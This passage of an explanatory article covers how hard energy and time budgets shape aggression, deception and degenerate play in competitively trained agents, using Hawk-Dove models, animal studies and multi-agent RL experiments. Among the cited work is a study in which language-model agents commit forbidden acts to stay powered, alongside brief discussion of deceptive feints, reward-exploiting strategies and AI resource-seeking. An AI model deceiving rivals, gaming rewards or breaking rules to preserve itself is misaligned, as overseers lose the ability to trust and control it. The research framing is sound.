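# How hard physical resource budgets change the strategies agents learn under competitive training

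## What is a hard resource budget, and what counts as aggression, deception or degenerate play?

Competitive training produces skilled software agents by making them play against one another. A learning algorithm, not a programmer, selects their moves by keeping whatever wins, which is sometimes an attack on the rival, a feint, or a trick that exploits a gap in the rules. A simulator may place no limit on an agent's energy or effort, but a physical robot has a finite battery and limited operating time. Whether such limits make attacks and tricks rarer or more common is a question for game theory and robotics. The answer also bears on the argument that capable AI agents will tend to gather resources and power whatever their final goals.

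### How agents learn by competing

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent gets an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode (one complete run of the task).

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, applied this to sumo wrestling. Two simulated bodies, such as humanoids with 17 powered joints, face each other in a round ring. An agent gets 1,000 points for knocking its rival down or pushing it out, and the loser gets minus 1,000. In a draw both get minus 1,000, so stalling is no better than losing. A body that cannot yet stand almost never wins by luck, so early in training the agents also received small rewards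 at every step for standing and staying near the centre, minus a penalty for effort. These faded to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, after which only the result of the bout counted.

The opponents came from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Always facing the newest version worked badly because one side could pull ahead early and leave the other unable to recover, so Bansal and colleagues drew opponents at random from the older versions. The humanoids learned to hold a stable fighting stance and knock rivals over with their heads. In another run, one agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring, though the reward had no term for either move.

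Competitive coevolution produces similar results through simulated evolution, scoring each population against the other. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, evolved predator robots alongside prey robots. A predator scores more the sooner it touches the prey, and the prey gets the rest of the available score. The algorithm makes 40 slightly altered copies of a controller, scores each one, and shifts the controller towards the better copies. A rising score may mean only that the current opponents have a weakness. In early experiments of this kind, robots tended to drop strategies and rediscover them later.

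The sumo wrestlers had no limit on their total energy use, and the penalty for effort disappeared after the opening phase of training. Time was the only resource they could run out of. Their head-butting is evidence of what competition produces when energy is neither limited nor penalized, so it is a natural starting point for asking what a budget would change.

### Spending limits, survival requirements and scarcity

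People use "limited resources" for several situations that affect behaviour differently. A spending limit caps how much the agent can use up. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with an hour of charge uses almost none of it sitting still, but can clean for only an hour. A survival requirement is an amount the agent must obtain to keep operating. A solar-powered farm robot that draws current even when parked will shut down unless it reaches sunlight, so doing nothing is dangerous. Scarcity is a shortage of the contested resource relative to what the competitors could use, as when two warehouse robots share one charging dock.

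Battery capacity and the supply of docks can vary independently. The warehouse robots could have large batteries but too few docks, or small batteries and plenty of docks. A small battery leaves a robot less able to fight, while a shortage of docks gives it a reason to. An experimenter who "makes resources scarce" can change both at once and then can't tell which one changed the behaviour.

In constrained learning, the same notation can express both spending limits and survival requirements. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat a fuel tank as a budget and the fuel each road uses as a cost. Refuelling is then a negative cost, and a negative budget means the agent must collect at least a certain amount. The two kinds of constraint affect strategy differently, because an agent can always meet a pure spending limit by doing nothing but cannot meet a survival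 requirement that way.

### The energy constraint, and why the agent must see it

Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2023), in *A Rolling Horizon Game Considering Network Effect in Cluster Forming*, write down a spending limit for both sides of a contest. An attacker jams the radio links of a network, and a defender restores links by boosting the signal. The attacker starts with a stock of energy $\kappa$ and receives a further $\rho$ at every step. If $e_m$ is the energy it uses at step $m$, then for every step $k$

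$$e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_k \;\le\; \kappa + \rho k .$$

The energy the attacker uses in a step is proportional to the number of links it jams, and strong jamming, which the defender cannot undo, uses more energy per link. The defender has a constraint of the same form, with its own energy stock and supply rate. Nugraha and colleagues calculate both sides' strategies instead of training agents, so their work defines a hard budget clearly but provides no evidence about learning.

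Suppose the stock is 6 units, the supply is 1 unit a step, and jamming a link takes 2 units. The attacker can empty its stock by jamming three links at the start, after which it can jam only one link every second step. Or it can spend slowly and keep most of its stock in reserve. Setting the supply $\rho$ to zero leaves a fixed stock, like a battery with no charger. The inequality has to hold at every step, not only at the end. McMahan and Zhu call this an anytime constraint and require it to hold with probability one.

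A policy can only respect such a limit sensibly if it can tell how much is left. Write $b_k$ for the energy available at step $k$. It starts at $\kappa$ and changes by the rule

$$b_{k+1} = b_k - e_k + \rho ,$$

and the agent may choose only actions with $e_k \le b_k$. The number $b_k$ has to join the state, meaning the information on which the agent acts, because the same scene can call for different moves at 90% charge and at 5%.

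Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem with a toy game in which time is the limited resource. The agent starts in place A, where staying earns nothing. Jumping to place B earns 1 point, but the agent cannot leave B and loses a point for every further step there. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent without a clock cannot learn this plan because A looks the same at every step, so the best it can do is stay there. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that a policy that ignores how much of its budget it has used can be arbitrarily bad, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. It is either too cautious or risks exceeding the budget. They add the running total of resource use to the state and offer the agent only actions that cannot break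 the budget, after which standard reinforcement learning methods apply.

In a contest, the rival's reserves matter as well. Mguni (2024), in *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs*, analyses a two-player game in which each side has a fixed number of actions, and includes both players' remaining counts in the state. Letting agents see their rivals' reserves is a design choice that affects which strategies they can learn, because an agent can bluff about its reserves only if the rival cannot see them.

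A limit can also constrain an agent that cannot respond to it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of language-model agents negotiated a job offer within four to six minutes. Pairs running GPT-5.1 closed 4% of deals when told the total time only at the start, and 32% when shown the remaining time at every turn. They closed nearly all deals when the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds. An experiment that hides the remaining budget therefore tests whether agents can track it rather than how they respond to it.

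### Why a penalty is not a budget

Designers often model a battery with a soft penalty, which deducts reward for each unit of energy used. Suppose an attack earns 10 points and uses 5 units of energy, and the penalty is 0.8 points per unit. After the 4-point penalty, the attack still earns 6 points, so an agent that maximises reward will attack. If the agent instead has a hard budget with 3 units left, it cannot attack, however many points the attack would earn.

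A penalty and a cap also differ when the agent has enough energy to attack. Suppose it expects two openings, one now worth 6 points and one later worth 10. With a penalty of 4 points per attack, it takes both, for a net 2 plus 6 points. Under a cap that leaves it 5 units of energy, enough for one attack, it skips the first opening and waits for the second. If the later opening has only an even chance of appearing, its expected value falls to 5 points, and the agent does better to attack now. A penalty subtracts the same amount for every attack, while under a cap, attacking now means giving up whatever the energy could have gained later, which depends on what the agent expects its rival to do. An agent that holds back to save energy for a better attack is not peaceful in any useful sense.

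Could the designer just raise the penalty? At 2.1 points a unit the attack costs 10.5 and the agent never makes it, but then it holds back with a full battery too, where a cap would have let it strike. *CSPO* (2026) gives the general result: a smooth penalty typically reproduces a constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Chance makes matters worse. *SARC* (2026) works through a case in which a forbidden event is rare and the risky action that may cause it pays well. A fine of size $M$ for an event with probability $\epsilon$ costs only $\epsilon M$ on average, so for any finite fine there is a risk small enough to be worth taking. (Penalties can open loopholes of their own, too.)

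A budget that holds only on average doesn't cap what an agent uses in any one episode. An agent that uses nothing in half its episodes and 6 units in the other half averages 3, but a 3-unit battery could not power it through the 6-unit episodes. McMahan and Zhu note that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas", and show that policies built for average limits can exceed an anytime limit, which must hold at every moment, by any margin.

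Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, compared hard caps with cost signals, though only in single-agent tasks. In one task, agents dosed insulin for a simulated diabetic patient. Two agents that learned about the budget through a cost signal gave too little insulin and kept blood glucose in range for 11 to 12% of the day, against 91% for the best agent under a hard cap. This gap does not establish that penalties cause inactivity, because another agent with a learning algorithm similar to those two reached only 13% under the hard cap. Mguni and colleagues also warn that the type of learner may explain the gap.

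### Recognising aggressive, deceptive and degenerate strategies

Words like "aggression" and "deception" invite guesses about motives. For trained policies it is safer to define them by what an observer can record.

An aggressive strategy harms, removes or drives off a rival in order to gain. The simplest way to measure aggression is to count attacks. In the widely used games Harvest and CleanUp, agents gather apples and can "zap" one another, which sends the victim to a random spot, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the total number of zaps per episode. Attempts and hits should be reported separately because they can change at different rates. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), one type of agent attempted about 11,000 zaps over training in self-play and landed 3,300. A variant that could switch to defection,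 facing opponents trained by another algorithm, attempted 60,000 and landed 12,000, so attempts were more than five times as high but hits less than four times. Under an energy budget, attempts and hits could even move in opposite directions, since an agent with few shots has reason to aim carefully. Neither count shows whether attacking benefited the attacker. To test that, the experimenter has to make the attack harmless and see whether the attacker's score drops.

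A deceptive strategy gains by leading a rival to act on a false expectation, whether or not it does so intentionally. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites a narrower definition, which covers only false communication that benefits the communicator and would exclude a wrestler's feint. Measuring deception requires detecting both the rival's mistake and the deceiver's gain. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the party game Among Us, treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes, and measures its effect on outcomes. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) defines a "deception bonus" as the extra payoff that deceptive play can earn over non-deceptive play.

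By this standard, the sumo sidestep is a doubtful case. Bansal and colleagues describe the agent as trying to fool its opponent, but a plain dodge would look the same on video. Their penalty-kick game has a better candidate, a kicker that moves quickly left and right near the ball before shooting. One could test whether this is deception by hiding the kicker's movements from the goalkeeper. If the feint stops helping the kicker score when the goalkeeper cannot see it, it was working by changing what the goalkeeper expected.

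A degenerate strategy scores well while defeating the purpose of the task. Its sign is a gap between the training reward and a separate measure of success. Bansal and colleagues produced one on purpose by never fading out the early step-by-step rewards. Their sumo agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. They lost clearly to agents trained on the result of the bout, with win rates averaged over 800 games.

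### What a controlled test needs

The cleanest test is to train agents on the same game with and without the budget and change nothing else. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) uses roughly this design for a related question. It runs one simulated ocean world at three attack strengths, with four random seeds for each. When the damage per attack was halved, attacks per agent and kills per attack both fell considerably. That is an actuation limit, which caps how forcefully each action works but not the total number of attacks. A budget experiment would hold the force fixed and cap the total. The agents without a budget should still have a gauge that always reads full, so that both groups receive the same inputs.

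An experiment needs several seeds, because the sumo wrestlers learned different tricks in different runs. It also needs several budget sizes and a check that the agents reach the limit. Mguni and colleagues did this in a running task, using caps of 50, 100 and 200 interventions and an uncapped version, with five seeds each. They confirmed that the capped agents used their full budget. In their tests, a standard agent's average score fell from 1,676 without a cap to 29 with a cap of 200, because its body had no power for most of each 1,000-step episode. A wrestler with that little power would attack less, but only because it could hardly do anything.

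Raw counts of attacks are a poor measure of aggression, because a budget that shortens agents' lives can lower the count without making them less aggressive. An experimenter can instead divide the count by energy spent, steps active, or opportunities to attack. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), which puts language-model agents in a simulation where staying active uses up power, divides each agent's forbidden acts by the number of turns it was active.

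The remaining difficulty is that agents trained with a budget have met only budgeted rivals, so a difference in their behaviour may come from those rivals rather than from their own budget. Nolfi and Pagliuca address the general problem with a cross-test, which pits the best agents from several independent runs against the best opponents from other independent runs. For budgets, it makes sense to also swap the limits at test time. The budget has changed what an agent learned if the agent was trained on a battery and stays restrained after the limit is lifted. If an agent that never had a battery stops attacking as soon as it gets one, the cap is only blocking its actions.

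## What does game theory predict when fighting costs energy or time?

Game theory provides a baseline for judging trained agents. Researchers can use it to calculate which mix of strategies is stable when each competitor's payoff depends on what the others do. They can then increase the energy a fight uses, keep everything else the same, and recalculate the stable mix.

### Hawks, doves and the share V/C

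The standard model of animal fighting is the Hawk-Dove game, which goes back to work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. Two animals meet over a piece of food that adds $V$ to an animal's fitness, roughly the number of offspring it will leave. In the version that *Evolutionary games on graphs* sets out, two doves share the food and get $V/2$ each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, which escapes unhurt. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win $V$ or suffer an injury that lowers its fitness by $C$, so the average payoff is $(V-C)/2$.

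Let $h$ be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. The average payoffs are

$$W_H = h\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-h)\,V, \qquad W_D = (1-h)\,\frac{V}{2}.$$

Rare hawks do well because they mostly meet doves. If injury costs more than the food is worth ($C > V$), common hawks do badly because they mostly meet each other. The share settles where the two payoffs are equal, and setting $W_H = W_D$ gives $V - hC = 0$, or

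$$h = \frac{V}{C}.$$

With $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, the stable share of hawks is 0.40. This can mean that 40% of animals always fight, or that every animal fights 40% of the time. If the value of the food, $V$, exceeds the cost of injury, $C$, hawks always do better and their share goes to 1.

### Charging the fighters for energy

Suppose each of two fighting hawks also spends energy worth $e$. Their expected payoff drops to $(V-C)/2 - e$, and the same calculation gives

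$$h = \frac{V}{C + 2e}.$$

The 2 is there because each fighter always spends the energy but has only an even chance of being injured. With $e = 1$, the share of hawks falls from 0.40 to 0.33. The fraction of meetings that end in a fight falls faster, from 16% to 11%, because a fight requires two hawks and so this fraction is $h^2$.

A lone hawk among doves never has to fight and so never spends $e$, which means no finite value of $e$ brings the share of hawks to zero. If attacking uses energy even when the victim runs away, so that every hawk spends $k$ at every meeting, the share becomes $(V-2k)/C$, which is 0.20 at $k = 1$ and zero at $k = 2$. A simulator in which charging at a rival drains the battery should therefore discourage aggression much more than one in which only grappling drains it.

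Avoiding a fight can also use energy. In a worked example from the College of the Holy Cross, food is worth 50, an injury subtracts 100, and two doves that meet each lose 10 by displaying until one gives up. With these payoffs, the stable share of hawks is 58%, compared with 50% if displaying used no energy. Energy use therefore lowers aggression only where fighting uses more energy than the peaceful option.

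So far $e$ has been a constant, like a soft penalty, but under a hard budget it depends on what the animal could gain by using the energy later. An animal with full reserves and only one contest left before it can feed freely loses no later gains by using energy to fight, so its $e$ is zero and the share returns to 0.40. For an animal with many contests ahead and little in reserve, $e$ can be large.

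### When the loser starves

In a version of the game with a survival requirement, half the food is too little to live on, and an animal that gets none starves whether or not it is injured. The payoff is therefore the chance of surviving. Two doves share the food and both die. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk survives and the dove dies. When two hawks fight, only the winner survives, so each has an even chance.

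| Payoff to | Standard game (V = 4, C = 10) | Fighters also spend e = 1 | Survival requirement (chance of surviving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk meeting hawk | −3 | −4 | 1/2 |
| Hawk meeting dove | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Dove meeting hawk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dove meeting dove | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stable share of hawks | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1 |

Hawk now does better than dove against either opponent, by 1/2 to 0 against a hawk and by 1 to 0 against a dove, so the share of hawks rises to 1. Injury no longer affects the result because the loser would have starved anyway. The energy spent fighting doesn't affect it either, as long as the winner has enough left to survive. If even the winner starves, hawk and dove do equally well against a hawk, and hawk keeps only its advantage against doves. Making fights more harmful or draining therefore reduces fighting when losers can survive to feed later, but may have no effect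 when they can't.

If two doves tossed a coin for the food instead of splitting it, each would have an even chance of surviving. But when a hawk met a dove, the hawk would still be certain to survive and the dove would still die.

The extreme result does depend on how bad the alternative is. Let $s$ be the chance that an animal which leaves unhurt finds food elsewhere in time, and suppose that the loser of a fight always dies. Half a share is still no help, so a dove survives with probability $s$ whomever it meets. A hawk survives with probability $1 - h/2$. If $s$ is below one half, hawk is better against everyone. Above that, the two balance at

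$$h = 2(1-s),$$

which gives 0.80 when $s = 0.6$ and 0.40 when $s = 0.8$. A small battery does not in itself lower $s$. A battery that keeps draining while the robot waits does, and so does a shortage of other chargers.

### Reserves and the time left

Real competitors usually differ in how badly they need a resource. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of energy at dusk to survive the night and has one meeting left over a food item worth 4 units. With 11 units, it will survive if it avoids a fight, so it should play dove. With 7, it should fight for the whole item, because half would bring it only to 9. With 5, it will die even if it wins, so its choice doesn't affect its survival. But if it had 5 units and two meetings left, it could reach 11 by getting one whole item and half of another, so it would have to play hawk at least once.

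Behavioural ecologists have solved a full version of this game for animals that minimise their risk of dying over a season in which they do not breed. Under the stable rule, an animal plays hawk when its reserves are below a threshold $c^*(t)$, which depends on the time of day $t$, and otherwise plays dove. No animal randomises, and one that departs from the rule does worse. The share of hawks is the share of animals below the threshold, and it rises when food becomes less reliable or when animals use more energy. The effect of energy use is the opposite of that in $V/(C+2e)$, where the extra energy is spent on fights and makes them less attractive. Here animals spend it on staying alive, which pushes more of them below the threshold.

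The right threshold also depends on how the rest of the population behaves. *The Hawk-Dove game as an average-cost problem* (McNamara and colleagues, 1991) models animals that compete for one food item after another and can adjust their behaviour to their reserves. Each animal's costs depend on the average aggressiveness of the others, so its best policy and the population's behaviour have to be found together.

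The survival threshold is less sharp when an animal still has time to feed. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) shows that reserves below the threshold then keep some value, because the animal may make up the shortfall before dusk. As dusk approaches, that value shrinks towards zero and the switch at the threshold becomes sharp. Agents with a visible clock and a fixed deadline face the same structure, so one would expect aggression to be concentrated late in the episode, among those that are behind but could still catch up.

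### Do hungry animals really take more risks?

Ecologists applied the threshold argument to foraging, as the energy budget rule, before it was used in models of fighting. Under this rule, an animal should choose the more variable food source if its expected intake is too low to get it through the night, because it can survive only by getting more than expected, and the steadier source if its expected intake is enough. Early experiments on birds supported the rule.

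Most published tests have not found the predicted switch, and some have found the reverse. Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, let mice choose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a larger reward, with equal average payoffs. Well-fed mice had no preference, while mice deprived of food or water preferred the safe lever. Houston and Rosenström conclude that the data still don't support any simple general account of risk-taking over food, whether based on evolutionary advantage or on mechanism. Their theory gives one reason to expect mixed results. If an animal needs one amount of food to survive and a larger amount to breed as well, then whether it should gamble when it is between those two levels may depend on how much food it could gain or lose.

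Broader measures of risk support the theory better. Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2020), in *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, pooled 126 studies in which experimenters changed animals' diets and observed their responses to predators, unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar places. Poorly fed animals took about 26% more risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 38%. The effect was largest for feeding in the presence of a predator, where it roughly doubled, and close to zero for leaving a shelter to enter a new place. Results varied widely between species and studies, and there were some signs that inconclusive findings had gone unpublished.

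None of these were fights between rivals, and fights may well be different, because weakness makes an animal easier for a rival to beat but doesn't make a novel object more dangerous. Moran and colleagues note that good condition gives a clearer advantage in contests within a species, so well-fed animals might be the ones to take the risk. The limited direct evidence still suggests that hungry animals fight more. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* cites work on birds, mammals and insects in which food deprivation tended to increase aggression within a species. At least part of the increase arose because hungry animals move around more and so meet each other more often. A survival requirement could likewise increase a robot's attacks merely by sending it out to look for energy.

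On balance, the animal evidence makes it plausible that need increases risk-taking, but it does not confirm the sharp switch at a starvation threshold. Animals have habits and rules of thumb that evolved for many situations. Only experiments on reinforcement learners can show whether a learner trained on one game with a known deadline comes closer to the calculated optimum.

### Contests of endurance

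Some contests involve no injury. In a war of attrition, as the College of the Holy Cross describes it, two rivals display, and the prize goes to the one willing to spend more energy or time, or to accept more exposure to predators, so endurance is the budget. Suppose each minute of waiting uses up 1 unit of value and the prize is worth $V$ units. No fixed waiting time is stable, since a rival prepared to wait slightly longer would always win. In the stable strategy, each animal chooses its waiting time at random, with probability $\exp(-x/V)$ of being willing to continue after $x$ minutes. Each side then spends $V/2$ on average and wins the prize half the time, so together they use up the prize's whole value on average.

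Now suppose both animals have the same hard limit of $T$ minutes, both know it, and chance decides the winner if they reach it together. If $T$ is less than $V/2$, both stay to the end, because staying uses $T$ minutes for an even chance of the prize, while leaving early gives nothing. With $V = 4$ and $T = 1$, each animal gains 1 on average, compared with 0 without a limit. They gain more because the average contest is shorter, even though every contest now runs to the limit.

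Under a looser limit, animals drop out at random for the first $T - V/2$ minutes. Any that are left then stay until the end, because the remaining cost is no more than half the prize. At $T = 6$, 37% of animals are prepared to use up the entire budget, whereas only 22% would wait that long without a limit. An experimenter who counted how often agents exhausted themselves would conclude that the budget had made them more stubborn, even though the average energy spent per animal is still $V/2$.

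If two competing animals have different reserves and both can see this, the one with less should leave at once, since it cannot outlast its rival. When reserves are hidden, either animal can bluff.

### Fights that take up time

Fighting also takes time that animals could spend on other meetings. *Interaction times change evolutionary outcomes* (Křivan and Cressman, 2017) includes this lost time in the Hawk-Dove game. Every animal is always in a pair, and the average time a pair stays together depends on the two strategies. Separated animals immediately pair up again at random. Fitness is payoff per unit of time. All meetings last equally long except those between two hawks.

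When all meetings last equally long, the share of hawks is the usual $V/C$, where $V$ is the value of the food and $C$ is the harm from injury. If $C$ is greater than $V$, longer fights lower this share, and very long ones drive it towards zero. In the model, with $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, the share falls from 0.40 to 0.29 if a fight lasts four times as long as any other meeting.

The more surprising case is cheap fighting. If food is worth more than injury costs, the standard game makes everyone a hawk. Křivan and Cressman find that a stable mixture of hawks and doves can also exist, provided that the time for a fight, relative to other meetings, exceeds

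$$3 - \frac{C}{V} + 2\sqrt{1 - \frac{C}{V}} .$$

When the value of food is twice the loss from an injury, this is about 3.9. At five times the normal length, a population that starts with fewer than about 95% hawks settles at about 49%. A population that starts above 95% becomes all hawks, because the all-hawk state remains stable. A time limit can therefore make peaceful play possible, but the outcome depends on the initial share of hawks. The outcome of a training run may similarly depend on its initial random policy.

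The prediction for short fights depends on how fitness is measured. In the same example, as fights become nearly instantaneous, the share of hawks falls to 0.33 if fitness is the average of payoff per unit of time, but rises to 0.70 if fitness is average payoff divided by average time. Only the effect of longer fights holds under both measures. The model also assumes that a free animal finds a new partner at once. Where rivals are hard to find, an animal gains less by breaking off a fight, so lost time should deter it less.

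In two later models, time delays affect how common each strategy becomes. In *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021), each strategy has its own delay, and in games with a stable mixture the strategy with the longer delay becomes rarer. Krivan and Cressman (2022) measured the cost of fighting as lost time, including recovery time, which differs for winners and losers. Those times determine whether the population ends up all hawks, ends up mixed, or goes to either all hawks or all doves depending on its starting mix. That last outcome never occurs in the standard game with a positive cost of injury.

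### Attackers that run out of energy

In the games so far, an animal can always choose to fight, however little it has left, but under a hard budget it cannot fight once it has too little. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations mediated by limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) models such a budget. Each individual holds a stock of a resource, receives more from the environment at random, and splits into two when its stock passes a fixed level $E_s$. Cooperators never attack. Exploiters spend $E_c$ from their stock to take up to $E_r$ from a random partner, so an exploiter with less than $E_c$ cannot attack.

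Since $E_r$ is larger than $E_c$, robbery looks profitable and exploiters ought to take over. But a victim may hold less than $E_r$, and the more exploiters there are, the poorer their victims become. The average haul falls until it only just covers the cost of an attack, at which point exploiters have no advantage left. For the case where deaths are rare compared with attacks, Requejo and Camacho estimate the stable share of cooperators as

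$$\rho = \frac{E_c}{E_r - E_r^2/(2E_s)} ,$$

which applies when the result lies between 0 and 1. If individuals split at 1,000 units and an attack costs 160 to steal up to 400, half the population are cooperators. The estimate is rough, but their simulations show the same regions of coexistence.

*Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) uses a simpler model to compare the case where individuals need the resource only to reproduce with the case where they also need it to survive. Each individual holds either one unit or none. Attacking requires a unit, which the attacker loses with probability $q$.

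If the resource matters only for reproduction, cooperators can survive alongside exploiters but never eliminate them. Cooperators survive only if $q$ is high or exploiters make many attacks in a lifetime. With $q = 0.7$, cooperators die out at one attack per lifetime and persist at ten. Frequent attacks help cooperators because exploiters also rob each other, so fewer exploiters have the unit they need to reproduce. If individuals also need the resource to survive, one with an empty stock dies when someone attacks it or when its upkeep falls due. Exploiters then take over when $q$ is below 0.62, cooperators take over when it is above 0.72, and the two coexist only between those values.

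A survival requirement favours attack when competitors can meet it only by taking from one another. It can favour restraint when they can meet it peacefully and attacking uses up the same reserves. In the Hawk-Dove game, the requirement made every animal a hawk because backing down was fatal. In Requejo and Camacho's model, it can eliminate the attackers. The environment feeds everyone, so a cooperator can live without attacking, while an exploiter that spends its last unit on a failed robbery is close to death.

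In both of those papers, changing the total supply of the resource changes the size of the population but not the mix of strategies. Requejo and Camacho (2013) hold the number of individuals fixed in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, as a shortage of space might, so a smaller supply leaves less for each individual. Cooperators survive when the rate of attack divided by the supply per individual is above a critical value of roughly $1/q^3$, and only exploiters remain when it is below. At $q = 0.5$ the exact threshold is 7.58. Scarcity protects cooperators because few exploiters have stored enough of the resource to attack at any given moment.

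This is the best theoretical case that a hard limit on energy makes aggression rarer, but it assumes very simple attackers. Their behaviour is inherited and fixed, and they attack at random, even when the victim has nothing. A learning agent could save its energy for rivals worth robbing. That would weaken the limit's protection against aggression, since much of it comes from attackers wasting energy on poor victims and on each other.

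### What learning agents do in similar games

Trained agents do learn hawk and dove roles. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two reinforcement learners to reach opposite sides of a grid 64 squares wide by crossing each other's path. Each agent got a reward for arriving, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every frame it took. One agent learned to go straight and the other learned to step aside or wait, even though their starting positions were symmetrical and they could have solved the task by both giving way a little. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight.

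An agent gets the most reward by going straight while the other yields, a little less by yielding, and far less from a collision, which is the ordering in Hawk-Dove. The agents are competing for time, so without a penalty for delay, going straight would gain nothing over yielding. But Reddi and Vinnicombe did not train a version without the time penalty and do not report how many runs they made, so the experiment does not show that the penalty caused the roles. A stronger test would replace this soft penalty with a hard deadline too short for any detour. Yielding would then mean failure, and if a collision were no worse than failure, both agents should go straight.

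Larger groups form rankings. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents on Chicken, a game with the same structure. A hawk facing a dove got 5 and the dove got −2. Two doves got 0 each and two hawks got −10 each. Each agent could see only which opponent it faced. Within each pair, one agent came to play mostly hawk and the other mostly dove, and these relationships formed a hierarchy. Which agent ended up on top was arbitrary, with the 300 populations producing 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of those hierarchies contained a cycle in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

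Pairs could settle into fixed roles because agents recognized their opponents. The more often Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's identity with a random one, the less likely pairs were to settle into these roles. Hierarchies could also be passed on to new agents. When two experienced agents were placed among four untrained ones, the newcomers reproduced the original ranking among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%. An untrained agent that plays hawk against an experienced superior usually gets a payoff of −10, so it soon learns not to play hawk against that agent.

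These populations show why the formula $V/(C+2e)$ may mislead about agents that recognize one another. Without recognition, Rachum and colleagues' payoffs give a stable hawk share of 5/13, or 38%, and about 15% of meetings would be fights. In a perfect hierarchy, aggression measured by the choice of hawk rises to half of all moves, but there are no fights.

Making fights use energy and requiring energy for survival would have opposite effects on a dominance hierarchy. Rachum and colleagues set no energy budget, and suggest a cost of dominance only as a future addition. If fights used up both sides' energy, a settled pair would behave as before, because it does not fight, and the subordinate would have one more reason to yield. With a survival requirement, however, a subordinate that would starve by yielding has no reason to respect the ranking, so the fights that the hierarchy had prevented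 should return.

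## Do agents fight more when the resource they compete for is scarce?

In game-theoretic models, scarcity can either increase or reduce fighting. In the Hawk-Dove game, an animal that cannot survive on half the resource has to fight for all of it. In Requejo and Camacho's model of a fixed-size population, scarcity leaves most attackers without enough resources to attack. In an influential early experiment, trained agents were more aggressive when food was scarce, but attacking used none of their energy.

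### Two agents and a patch of apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a grid-world game called Gathering in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). An agent gets 1 point for collecting an apple, which then disappears for a set number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and hitting a rival twice "tags" it, removing it from the game for a while. Tagging earns neither agent any points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

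Each agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each available action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged agent stayed out. They measured aggression as beam shots per unit of time that both agents were in play.

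Agents fired their beams most where apples returned slowly and a tagged rival was removed for a long time. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in an agent's beam use were almost always increases. When apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, agents did not learn to attack, because removing the rival gained them nothing.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", which is easy to misread because the cost falls on the agent that gets tagged. The agent that fires gets more time alone with the apples when the removal is longer. In the Hawk-Dove game, a higher cost of injury deters hawks because a dove never risks injury. In Gathering, an agent that holds fire can still get tagged, so it is not surprising that a higher conflict cost produced more attacks.

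Firing took up only one step, so the experiment varied scarcity and the payoff from a successful attack but did not give agents a limited budget for attacks. Scarcity probably also reduced what agents gave up by firing, since an agent surrounded by apples misses one when it stops to shoot, while an agent waiting for the next apple to appear does not. Some of the extra beam use may therefore be idle shooting, and counting shots does not separate it from deliberate attacks.

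Leibo and colleagues also matched agents trained with plentiful apples against agents trained with scarce ones and compared their payoffs. In most of the settings where individual and joint interests conflicted, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Two aggressive agents took turns tagging each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got no time alone with them. Agents therefore had a defensive reason to fire as well as a greedy one. Counting shots in the same matches would also show whether agents trained under scarcity stay aggressive when food is plentiful.

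### Patience, experience and network size

In a second game, Wolfpack, cooperating takes more skill than acting alone. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, which reflects the idea that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers. Wolves made more joint captures when the bonus for them was larger and when the capture distance was longer. They learned to do this either by meeting first and hunting together or by finding the prey and waiting beside it for the partner.

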